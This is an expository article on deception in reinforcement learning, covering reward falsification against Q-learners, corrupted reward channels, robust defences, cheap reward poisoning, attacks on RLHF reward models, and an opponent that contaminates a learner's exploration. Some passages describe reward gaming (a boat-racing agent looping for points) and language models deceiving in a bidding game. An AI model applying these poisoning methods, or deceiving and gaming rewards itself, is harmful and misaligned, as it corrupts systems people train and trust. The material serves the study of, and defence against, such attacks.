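# How deception affects reinforcement learning agents, from gridworlds to multi-party games

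## What deception means for an agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games, control machines and negotiate, and companies use it as part of training large language models. The agent learns its task only from its rewards and observations. If either is misleading, it will learn the wrong thing, and other agents in the same environment may benefit from that.

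Below, the learner is the agent whose behaviour is being shaped by reward. The deceiver is the agent or outside party that misleads another. An observer is an agent that watches another and infers its goal or role.

### A learner in a corridor

A gridworld is a toy environment of cells through which an agent moves one step at a time. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the middle three cells and can move up or down. The episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

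The agent's cell is the state, its move is the action and the payment is the reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ at 0, only the final step to the goal has value. With γ at 1, every move except the one into the top end cell is worth 1, because the agent can still reach the goal later, so it has no reason to hurry. With γ at 0.9, the shortest path is best.

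Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move the learner applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is the step size. The bracket is the difference between the move's value, as estimated after taking it, and the table's earlier prediction. If the table starts with all zeros, η = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first episode to reach the goal gives "down" a value of 1 in the cell next to the goal. A later episode gives "down" 0.9 in the cell above that, and another gives it 0.81 one cell higher. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks suitably, the table provably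 converges to the correct values.

The learned values are correct only for the rewards the learner receives. Suppose someone gives the learner a false reward of 2 for entering the top cell. The same arithmetic now gives "up" values of 2, 1.8 and 1.62 in the three middle cells, from top to bottom. These are higher than the values for "down" in all three cells, so the learner moves away from the real goal even though the algorithm is working as designed.

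Policy gradient methods replace the table with a policy function, whose adjustable parameters determine the probability of each action. After an episode, the learner shifts the parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. In the corridor, an episode that ends at the bottom reinforces every move in it, so the learner has to average over many episodes to separate useful moves from wasted ones. These policies can stay random, whereas Q-learning ends with a fixed choice in each state, which is a weakness in games like poker, where opponents can exploit a predictable player.

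### When the other agents learn too

If a second agent in the corridor can block the way, the result of moving down depends on that agent's policy. If the second agent is also learning, its policy keeps changing, so the rules of the environment seem to drift from the first agent's perspective. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it undermines the convergence guarantee. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) points out that an agent can also influence how the others' policies develop, because its actions become part of the histories from which they learn.

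Agents usually cannot see the full state of the environment. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this partial observability as the general case, in which each agent receives only its own observations. An agent can respond by keeping a belief, which assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, and updating it as observations come in. Many learners do not keep an explicit belief.

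Agents often train by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In two-player games, this can keep producing new tricks and counters. But according to *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), self-play can also stall in a cycle or equilibrium that takes little skill, and the resulting policies may fail even against weak opponents they didn't train against. A bluff learned in self-play may therefore work only on the agent's own copies.

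The scope for deception depends on how far the agents' interests conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the agents share one reward, from competitive (zero-sum) ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and from mixed-motive ones, where interests partly agree. With a shared reward, a lie that hurts the listener also hurts the liar. In a two-player zero-sum game, the listener has no reason to trust what a rival volunteers. Mixed-motive games leave more room for deception because the listener often benefits from listening.

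Analysts of all these games look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players confess and serve three years each, although they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

### Intent, belief and benefit

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews philosophers' long dispute over what counts as deception. The traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers honest mistakes, so some philosophers require intent. Others want to include omissions, or leaving someone with a false belief they already held.

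Ward and co-authors formalised the intentional version in 2023, using causal graphs of games. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definition, under which agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not share that belief. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. S intends an outcome if S would be content with a different policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

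Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore scores 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would lead to an attack and score only 1. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, but would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3. The weak signaller's choice to defend therefore meets all the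 conditions for deception.

Functional definitions of deception do not require intent. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses Bond and Robinson's (1988) definition, false communication that benefits the communicator. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require that a system systematically cause false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, but causing those beliefs need not be its goal. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sets three conditions. The receiver's action must actually or potentially benefit the signaller, it must be a rational response to the receiver's belief, and that belief must differ from the signaller's own. To rule out errors that happen to benefit the signaller, the survey looks for signals that recur, become more likely as their benefit to the signaller grows, and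 demonstrably change what the receiver does.

The functional approach is a better fit for agents without explicit beliefs. The causal-game definition can in principle cover them, but it requires rerunning the game with the hidden fact revealed, and a Q-table with no entry for that fact cannot use it. Sahbane and colleagues also check every possible setting of their games, which they expect may become intractable in larger games.

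The functional approach still needs some stand-in for belief, and *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. Its learner counts an opponent's past actions and plays whatever would have done best against them, so its "belief" is that the future will resemble the tally. In one game, the opponent picks one of two sides, and the learner gains a point if it matches the choice and loses a point if it doesn't. The learner can also sit out for a tiny sure gain. The opponent alternates between the sides. After the opening round, the learner sits out when the tally is even, and when the tally is uneven, it bets on the more frequent side and loses. The opponent earns about a point every two rounds, whereas the best strategy it could have announced in advance, flipping a fair coin, earns zero. Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference the deception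 bonus, and they class randomising as unpredictability rather than deception.

A workable definition for learning agents is that a deceiver causes another agent to act, or to update its policy, as if something false were true, and gains by it. Gain alone isn't enough to identify deception, since every winning move benefits the winner. Many experiments don't define deception, so readers often have to apply a definition like this one themselves.

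Whether an agent counts as deceptive can depend on the definition. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) measures deception by the listener's regret. A speaker is deceptive if the listener ends up with less reward than it would have had by acting on its prior beliefs. In the war game, the target would have held back anyway because nine in ten signallers are strong, so its regret is zero and, by this measure, the signaller did not deceive it.

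The weak signaller hid its type by defending, which looks the same from both types and so gives the target no information. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) uses two older terms, dissimulation for hiding what is true and simulation for showing what is false. An agent with two possible destinations dissimulates by keeping to a route that would suit either, and simulates by heading for the wrong one. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) draws a similar line between concealing a reward function and misleading an adversary who tries to infer it from behaviour. Hiding leaves an observer unsure, while successful simulation leaves it confident in a false belief. Speech allows something in between, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts remarks that merely invite a wrong belief as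 deception, alongside falsehoods and concealment.

### Where false information gets in

The experiments differ most in the channel that the deceiver uses.

- Reward. An attacker alters the payments themselves. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, proved that Q-learning still converges under bounded, stealthy falsification, and that if the false signals satisfy certain inequalities the learner acquires the policy the attacker wanted. Their later work, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lists sensors and actuators as further targets. A false sensor reading does its damage in stages, which *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (2020) follows from the agent's belief to its actions and rewards.
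- Another agent's exploration. Some learners nudge their actions at random and watch how their costs respond. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, analyse a deceiver that picks up a noisy signal of the victim's nudges and adds it to its own. The victim then credits its own nudges with cost changes that the deceiver caused. Nobody has tampered with its measurements.
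- Messages. A seller describes a house, and the buyer decides from the description whether to visit. Where messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody, game theorists call them cheap talk.
- Visible behaviour. An observer guesses where an agent is going from how it moves. One model in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) estimates the observer's beliefs from differences between Q-values, so that a step which makes little sense for one goal counts against that goal.
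- Concealed role. In the game that Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built, soldiers cannot tell who is on their side. Deceptive agents earn a bonus for actions that should lower the others' estimate of their true role.

Deception through any of these channels can occur during training or after it. Deception during training changes the policy, and the damage can persist after the deception ends. In the corridor, the learner keeps walking up after the false rewards stop, until enough new experience corrects the table. Deceiving an agent with a finished policy changes only what the agent does with that policy. A buyer program whose parameters no longer change may fall for a false description today, but tomorrow it will be just as capable and just as easy to fool. An observer that learns between encounters is vulnerable to both effects.

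### What experiments measure

Most experiments report some of the following measures, which often lead to different conclusions: the learner's or deceiver's return, the learner's final policy, the accuracy of the learner's beliefs about a hidden fact, and the speed of learning.

Return is the most common measure and the easiest to misread. From the middle of the corridor, the misled learner records a discounted return of 1.8, twice the 0.9 that an honest run would give it, but its true return is 0. Regret depends on the choice of baseline. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes regret as the shortfall from the best decision under full information. By that standard, the war game's target has a regret of one point every time a weak signaller defends, although its regret relative to its prior beliefs is zero.

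Deception does not always slow learning, so someone who watches only the learning curve can miss it. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the players' actions converge at the same optimal rate with or without the deceiver, but with the deceiver they converge to the neighbourhood of a different equilibrium.

Harm to a listener's beliefs does not always mean harm to its reward, since a false statement can help the listener. True statements can also mislead. The 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of short interactions. In the house-selling scenario, the ratings correlated at 0.67 with harm to the listener's beliefs, 0.34 with harm to its reward, and 0.70 with a combination of both. Measuring only how much beliefs change is not enough, because good information changes them too. The 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues therefore measures how far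 the listener's beliefs end up from the facts, which tracked human judgement more closely than counting falsehoods did.

Deceiving more does not necessarily mean winning more. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested language-model agents in a bidding game. In single-turn bidding, explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's density of deception from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates did not improve. In multi-turn bidding, one group of strong models had a win rate of 0.80 when the instructions did not mention deception and 0.66 when they allowed it.

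## Misleading and falsified rewards

Rewards can mislead a learner even when they are all genuine. If a small reward is easy to find and a larger one is not, a learner with limited time may learn to pursue the small one. Falsified rewards are a different problem because more experience only reinforces the learner's error.

### Traps built from genuine rewards

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed small arcade games whose rewards lead agents away from the best policy. The player has full access to the game's state and rules, so an agent with unlimited computing power could avoid the traps by checking every sequence of moves. Real agents need shortcuts, and each kind of trap exploits one of them.

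- Greed traps exploit agents that look only a few moves ahead. In DeceptiCoins, one path to the exit has a few coins close by, and another has more coins further along. Once the agent picks a path, a wall closes behind it.
- Smoothness traps exploit the assumption that good solutions lie near other good solutions. DeceptiZelda offers a short, safe route to a small reward and a corridor of enemies that leads to a large one. Most attempts at the corridor end in death, so a search that samples a few of them tends to drop the whole route.
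- Generality traps exploit rules learned from experience. In WaferThinMints, the first nine mints earn a point each and the tenth is fatal.

Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents from past game-playing competitions ten times each on every level. All were planning agents, which look ahead by simulating the game, and none solved every level. In 360 runs per level, the agents took the better course only 4 times on one level of DeceptiZelda and 13 times on the other. They did so 14 times in SisterSaviour. In that game, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only an agent that rescues all three can defeat an enemy worth 14 points.

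Agents that did well overall could still fall for particular traps. The top-ranked agent made the patient choice in only 2 of its 10 runs of Butterflies, a game in which waiting lets the prey multiply. A simple greedy search, ranked 33rd, did so 9 times. Most planners did well in WaferThinMints because they simulate each mint afresh, but three otherwise decent agents failed completely, probably because they had formed a general rule that mints are good.

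### How a deep learner failed

In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested A2C, a widely used policy gradient method with a neural network, on four of these games. A2C learned from screen pixels and had no simulator. The researchers trained five agents per level for five million frames and compared them with six planners that had 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

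| Level | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, small | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, medium | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, large | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 | 1.0 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 | 6.8 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |

*Average scores from Bontrager and colleagues.*

In DeceptiCoins, the learner found the better path when the map was small but settled for the nearby coins when it was large. It failed differently in Flower, where a flower is worth nothing as a seed and 10 points when fully grown, and starts growing again after each picking. The learner found a circuit through all the flowers and became faster at running it, until the flowers no longer had time to grow and its score fell. Its value estimates were wrong by then because it had learned them when it was slower.

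In Invest, the player can give points to one of three bankers and get more back later. The learner gave 3 points to the green banker, ran to a far corner and waited there for 5 points to come back. All five training runs ended in this routine, though the corner varied. The trip to the corner took about as long as the investment, so the learner had apparently come to treat it as part of what earned the points. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate dances when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did. The red banker earns twice as much per time step as the green one, but the learner had stopped using it early in training, when investing registered only as a loss. The learner still outscored five of the six planners.

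WaferThinMints reversed that ranking, with the learner scoring below every planner. A planner can detect that the tenth mint is fatal by simulating its next move, whereas the learner had to infer this from a small bar on its avatar. The planners tended to fail when the consequences of a move lay beyond their planning horizon, while the learner failed when its past experience was a poor guide to what an action would do now. The test covered one algorithm with default settings, and training on WaferThinMints had not converged, so the results do not show that deep learners in general must fail these games.

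Better exploration helps agents avoid some of these traps. Bontrager and colleagues liken DeceptiCoins to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random exploration almost never reached a reward. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2019, solved that game by storing the situations it had reached, returning to them and exploring from there. Other methods give the learner a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Both approaches help when the larger reward is simply far away. They would do less for the Invest learner, which had found a reward but misjudged what produced it. Anderson and colleagues also point out that a designer could build a game that punishes exploration, which would make curiosity a weakness.

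### Consistent lies about costs

As the corridor showed, a deceiver who can alter the reward can mislead even a learner with no weakness. Huang and Zhu's *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* gives the general theory for Q-learning. Their learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and they write β for the discount factor. The true cost of action a in state i is c(i, a), but the attacker reports c̃(i, a). They call an attack stealthy if it always reports the same false cost for the same state and action.

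Under a stealthy attack with bounded costs, the learner's table converges to the one solution of

Q̃\*(i, a) = c̃(i, a) + β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) min_b Q̃\*(j, b),

where p(i, j, a) is the probability of moving from i to j. Convergence survives because it never depended on the costs being true. Take any two tables whose entries differ by at most d, and put both through the right-hand side. The cost term is the same for both and the remaining term carries a factor of β, so the results differ by at most βd. Repeating this squeezes all starting tables towards a single answer. The attacker changes what that answer is, but the learning still settles down as usual.

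The same reasoning limits the damage. Let ‖·‖ denote the largest absolute entry of a table. The gap between the false and true solutions is at most the change in costs plus β times the gap itself:

‖Q̃\* − Q\*‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ + β‖Q̃\* − Q\*‖

Rearranging gives Huang and Zhu's bound:

‖Q̃\* − Q\*‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − β)

From this they derive a robust region around the true costs. Let D be the distance from Q\* to the nearest Q-table that would produce the attacker's chosen policy. If the attacker changes every cost by less than (1 − β)D, the learner cannot end up with that policy.

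Consider one state and two actions with costs 1 and 2, and let β be 0.9. Always taking the lower-cost action costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the true Q-values are 10 and 1 + 10 = 11. To make the second action look at least as good, the values would have to meet at 10.5, so D is 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees safety as long as no cost changes by more than 0.05. But both Q-values include the same future costs, so they differ only by the difference between the two reported costs. The policy flips only if the reported costs cross, which requires changing at least one of them by more than 0.5, even if the attacker raises the first and lowers the second. The bound is correct, but in this example it is ten times smaller than the change needed to flip the policy.

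The slack comes from attacks that raise both costs together. Adding 0.05 to each cost raises both Q-values by 0.5, as the bound allows, but leaves their order unchanged.

The bound can also be exact. Suppose the learner makes one free choice between two rooms and then stays there forever, with a cost of 1 per step in one room and 2 in the other. With β at 0.9, the Q-values of the choice are 9 and 18, D is 4.5 and the guaranteed margin is 0.45. An attacker can flip the choice by shifting every cost, including that of the initial choice, by slightly more than 0.45, upward for the first room and downward for the second, because these small changes accumulate over all future steps. The guarantee is most informative when a decision commits the learner for a long time.

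Huang and Zhu also give an exact condition. Let V(i) be the total discounted false cost of following the attacker's policy forever from state i. The learner acquires that policy if and only if, for every state i and every action a that the policy does not choose there,

c̃(i, a) + β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) V(j) > V(i).

Departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it must always appear to have a higher cost than following it throughout. In the two-action example, this means the first reported cost must exceed the second.

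### The reservoir

Huang and Zhu illustrate the theory with a simulated hydroelectric reservoir, which can be full, half full or low. The learner opens or shuts a valve that feeds the turbine. Shutting it when the reservoir is full risks an overflow and incurs a cost of 30, while opening it generates electricity worth 5. When the costs are not falsified and β is 0.8, the learner opens the valve if the reservoir is full or half full and shuts it if the reservoir is low, to save water.

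An attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full. Here D is 17.66, so the robust region has a radius of 0.2 × 17.66 = 3.532, and an attacker who can change each cost by at most 3.5 cannot succeed. Solving the exact condition with the same figures shows that the attacker would actually have to shift costs by more than 17.66, five times the guaranteed amount. An attacker who changed only the cost of shutting the valve at full level would have to report a gain of more than 5.3 instead of a cost of 30, which a simple check for implausible values might catch.

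Size limits are less useful when the attacker has full control over a few costs. Huang and Zhu consider a second target policy, which shuts the valve when the reservoir is full and opens it otherwise. An attacker who can falsify costs only at the full level can always induce this policy, whatever the true costs are at other levels. The attacker reports very high costs for both actions when the reservoir is full, with the lower of the two for shutting the valve. The learner then keeps the valve open at lower levels to avoid filling the reservoir, and drains water that it should be saving. An engineer investigating why the reservoir drains when low would find only true costs recorded at that level.

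An attacker can calculate such an attack in advance only if it knows how the reservoir responds to each action. To find the smallest falsification that would work, it must also know the true costs. Huang and Zhu call an attacker with all this information omniscient, and few real attackers would have it.

### Checking one source against another

A learner cannot detect a consistent lie in its rewards by studying them more carefully. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalized this as an impossibility theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their model covers rewards corrupted by bugs, faulty sensors or tampering. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

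With all rewards between 0 and 1, the proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r instead has true reward 1 − r. The corruption also differs, so that the observed rewards are identical in both worlds. The learner therefore has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true returns in the two worlds add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. As a result, no policy can bring its worst-case regret, measured against an agent that knows the true rewards, below half of the greatest possible regret.

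Learning therefore requires some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues show that knowing that at most q states are corrupt is not enough, even in environments where high rewards are common and the agent can move freely between states. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can still suffer almost the maximum regret. This is because it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state.

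The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In the kitchen, where the sensor works again, the robot could ask a person whether standing in the shower is really that valuable. They prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states (three, if q is 1). In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

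Cross-checking works here because the faults depend on where the robot is, not on what it is asking about. A deceiver who controls the channel could tell the robot the same lie about the shower whichever room it was in, and a majority vote would confirm the lie. Cross-checking protects against deliberate deception only if the deceiver cannot influence most of the sources.

When an agent cannot cross-check its rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less hard. Their quantilising agent explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. This helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. They tested it in a gridworld with one corrupt tile, which appeared to pay 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its observed reward averaged 0.92, but its true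 reward averaged less than 0.01. The quantilising agent, with a threshold of 0.8, averaged a true reward of 0.77, though results varied widely between runs depending on which tile it picked. With only one goal tile, its average fell to 0.05.

### Occasional corruption

Several recent defences assume that most rewards are genuine. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), Sreejeet Maity and Aritra Mitra model each reward as genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise let the attacker replace it with any number. They proved that corrupting a small fraction of rewards can make the errors of ordinary Q-learning arbitrarily large. For example, if one reward in a hundred is replaced with a million, the average reward is off by about ten thousand.

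The remedy is to average rewards in a way that limits the influence of extreme values. Maity and Mitra's *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) does this by keeping the past rewards for each state and action and taking their trimmed mean. The algorithm also rejects estimates outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, the error in the Q-values has one part that shrinks like 1/√T, as in ordinary Q-learning, and another of order √ε that does not shrink as T grows.

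No algorithm can do better than order √ε without further assumptions. Suppose ε is 0.01. One slot machine always pays 0, but an attacker replaces one payment in a hundred with 10. Another machine, without any tampering, pays 10 once in a hundred times and 0 otherwise. The learner sees the same payments from both, but the true averages are 0 and 0.1, which differ by √0.01. Any estimate it makes from these payments will therefore be off by at least 0.05 for one of the machines. Trimming away rare large payments protects the learner from the attack on the first machine but makes it undervalue the second.

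The corruption term in the 2025 guarantee grew when the learner rarely visited some state-action pair, although the theoretical minimum did not. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, closed this gap by updating the table less often. Their learner collects a batch of experience, computes robust averages from it and then makes a single update, which reduces the noise of updating on one sample at a time. The method also tolerates false reports of the next state, whose value enters the Q-learning update.

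These guarantees apply to small tables of states and actions, and the 2026 algorithm needs the expected amount of corruption as an input. They also do not cover the reservoir attack, because if every report for a given state and action gives the same false value, the trimmed mean equals that value.

### When poisoning is cheap

An attacker who alters rewards, often called a reward poisoner, may want to intervene as little as possible. In the corridor, reporting a false reward of 2 at the top cell works, but the attacker has to keep doing so in every episode. The attacker would falsify fewer rewards by leaving upward moves alone and reporting a penalty for every downward move, because the learner soon stops moving down and there is almost nothing left to falsify.

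*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out when this strategy is available in linear environments, where each state and action has a list of features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. An environment counts as attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow a target policy in nearly all episodes while the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

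Their test looks for false reward weights that meet two main requirements. The rewards for the target actions must stay the same, so that the attacker has nothing to alter when the learner obeys, and the target action must beat every alternative by some positive margin in each state that the target policy visits. A standard optimisation program finds the largest achievable margin. If it is positive, the attacker rarely has to alter rewards against any learner whose average regret goes to zero, since such a learner rarely picks actions that look inferior. If it is not, the environment is intrinsically robust, and the attacker must keep altering rewards even against a standard learner with no defences.

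What a learner assumes about rewards can make an environment harder to attack with falsified rewards. Suppose a learner must choose between dial settings 0, 1 and 2, and predicts reward as a straight-line function of the setting. An attacker who wants it to choose 1 cannot make that setting look best, because no straight line peaks in the middle. At most, the attacker can make all three settings look equal. If the learner instead kept a separate estimate for each setting, the attacker could make 0 and 2 look worse than 1. However, the straight-line assumption also prevents the learner from discovering when the middle setting really is best.

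Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applied the test to three simulated control tasks, in which the attacker wanted a car to climb the wrong hill, a running robot to go backwards and a pendulum to stay at a right angle. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained linear approximations of them. For each task, they used 100 approximations that the test classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. Judged by the learner's final behaviour, attacks succeeded on 97–100% of the attackable approximations and failed on 88–93% of the robust ones. The results support using the test to predict whether an attack on a given approximation will succeed. However, the same task could produce approximations of both kinds, so a "robust" result does not guarantee that the task itself is robust.

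### Learning without retraining, and learning together

Poisoning usually targets training, since an agent with a finished policy ignores the rewards it receives afterwards. Some recent agents, however, learn in context. A neural network with fixed parameters chooses each action based on a record of its recent actions and rewards. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) point out in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker can mislead such an agent after training by corrupting that record.

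One defence is to train the agent alongside a population of attackers. Each attacker learns to falsify a fraction of the rewards to reduce what the agent actually earns, while the agent learns to pick the best action from the corrupted record. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, the trained agent clearly outperformed algorithms designed to resist corruption. It also did better against attackers that adapt to its behaviour and in tasks with several states. The training requires uncorrupted practice environments and a source of correct answers, which may be hard to get outside simulations.

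Language models trained on human feedback get their rewards from a separate model of what people prefer, which can also be attacked. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RankPoison, which attacks this reward model. It also covers an attack by Wu and colleagues on teams of cooperating agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience.

Attacking several learners is harder because the best action for each may depend on what the others do. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An attacker wants both to choose right. Both choosing right and both choosing left are Nash equilibria, so agents that have settled on left have no reason to switch. The attacker can change this by reporting a reward of −0.1 instead of 1 to each agent when both choose left. Right is then better for each agent whatever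 the other does, so each can learn to choose it without coordination. Once both choose right, they receive their true reward of 1, and the attacker no longer has to falsify anything. Agents can also change each other's incentives openly, by giving each other real rewards.

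## Opponents that steer another agent's learning

An opponent can change what a learner converges to through legal moves alone, without tampering with the learner's rewards or observations. Most learners treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment, so an opponent that knows how a learner updates can choose its moves partly for their effect on the next update. Some of this steering is deceptive, but steering that involves no deception can harm the learner more.

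### Contaminating an experiment

In the deceptive bandit problem of Tang and colleagues, the victim learns which way to move by nudging its actions at random. In each round it draws a random direction μ₁, plays x₁ + δμ₁ instead of its current action x₁, observes the resulting cost J₁, and updates:

x₁ ← x₁ − η (n/δ) J₁ μ₁

Here δ is the size of the nudge, η is the step size and n is the number of quantities that make up an action. With a single quantity, μ₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so (n/δ) J₁ μ₁ averages out to

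[J₁(x₁ + δ) − J₁(x₁ − δ)] / 2δ,

which is roughly the slope of the cost. Any one update is mostly noise, but on average the learner moves downhill.

This works only if nothing else moves in step with the nudges. Before the deceiver acts, it picks up a signal Θ = Λμ₁ + w, where Λ distorts or weakens the nudge and w is noise. Γ is the average of Λ. The signal can be poor: if the deceiver misses one nudge in four, Γ just shrinks by a quarter. The deceiver multiplies the signal by a strength c, scales it by δ and adds it to its own nudge. The victim's average estimate of its slope then becomes

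∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁ + an error of order δ.

The first term is the effect of the victim's action on its own cost, which the victim is trying to estimate. The gradient ∇₂J₁ is the effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost, and the victim now attributes part of this effect to its own action. Smaller nudges by the victim do not remove the error, because the deceiver's response shrinks in proportion. The deceiver's own estimates stay accurate because it learns only from a separate random nudge.

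### Two producers

Suppose two producers make x₁ and x₂ units of the same good at no cost and sell them at a price of 1 − ½(x₁ + x₂). At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 2/3 of a unit and earns 0.222.

If the victim raises or lowers its output by 0.1 from there, it earns 0.217 either way, so on average its output doesn't change. When cΓ = 0.5, the deceiver's output rises by 0.05 on average when the victim's rises by 0.1, and falls by 0.05 when the victim's falls by 0.1. Raising output now earns the victim only 0.198, because the price drops further than the victim's extra output alone would cause, while lowering it earns 0.231. The victim therefore cuts production, and the deceiver responds by producing more.

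The victim's cost is its profit with the sign reversed, so ∇₁J₁ = x₁ + ½x₂ − 1 and ∇₂J₁ = ½x₁. Play settles where the victim's distorted slope and the deceiver's true slope are both zero:

x₁ + ½x₂ − 1 + 0.5 × ½x₁ = 0

x₂ + ½x₁ − 1 = 0

The solution is x₁ = 0.5 for the victim and x₂ = 0.75 for the deceiver. The victim earns 0.1875 and the deceiver 0.281. If the deceiver held its output at 0.75, the victim would do best by producing 0.625, but the victim's experiments lead it to produce 0.5. Tang and colleagues call this kind of steady state a deceptive Nash equilibrium.

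Their convergence theorem requires the game to be strongly monotone. Let G(x) list the slope of each player's cost in its own action. For some positive constant m and all pairs of outcomes x and y, the game must satisfy

⟨G(x) − G(y), x − y⟩ ≥ m‖x − y‖².

This guarantees a single equilibrium. If L limits how fast ∇₂J₁ can change as the actions change, play converges to the neighbourhood of the deceptive equilibrium whenever

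m − |c| L ‖Γ‖ > 0.

For the producers, m and L are both 0.5, so the guarantee covers any cΓ between −1 and 1. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the expected squared distance from the deceptive equilibrium after k rounds is at most M/(δ²k) + Rδ², where M and R are constants. The first term shrinks as k grows, and the second depends on δ, the size of the nudges.

As cΓ approaches 1, the deceiver's profit approaches 0.32, but a larger c worsens the constants in the guarantee and narrows the range in which the deceiver can set its own base action. If c has the wrong sign, the deception reduces the deceiver's profit. At cΓ = −0.5, the victim would expand its output to 1 and the deceiver's profit would fall to 0.125. This kind of deception also cannot change play if the leaked signal carries no information about how the deceiver affects the victim's cost.

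Tang and colleagues simulated two players dividing their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver intercepted a noisy version of 75% of the nudges. Averaged over 300 runs, play converged to near the deceptive equilibrium, where the victim uses 28% less of each resource than at the honest equilibrium and the deceiver's cost is about 1.15 lower.

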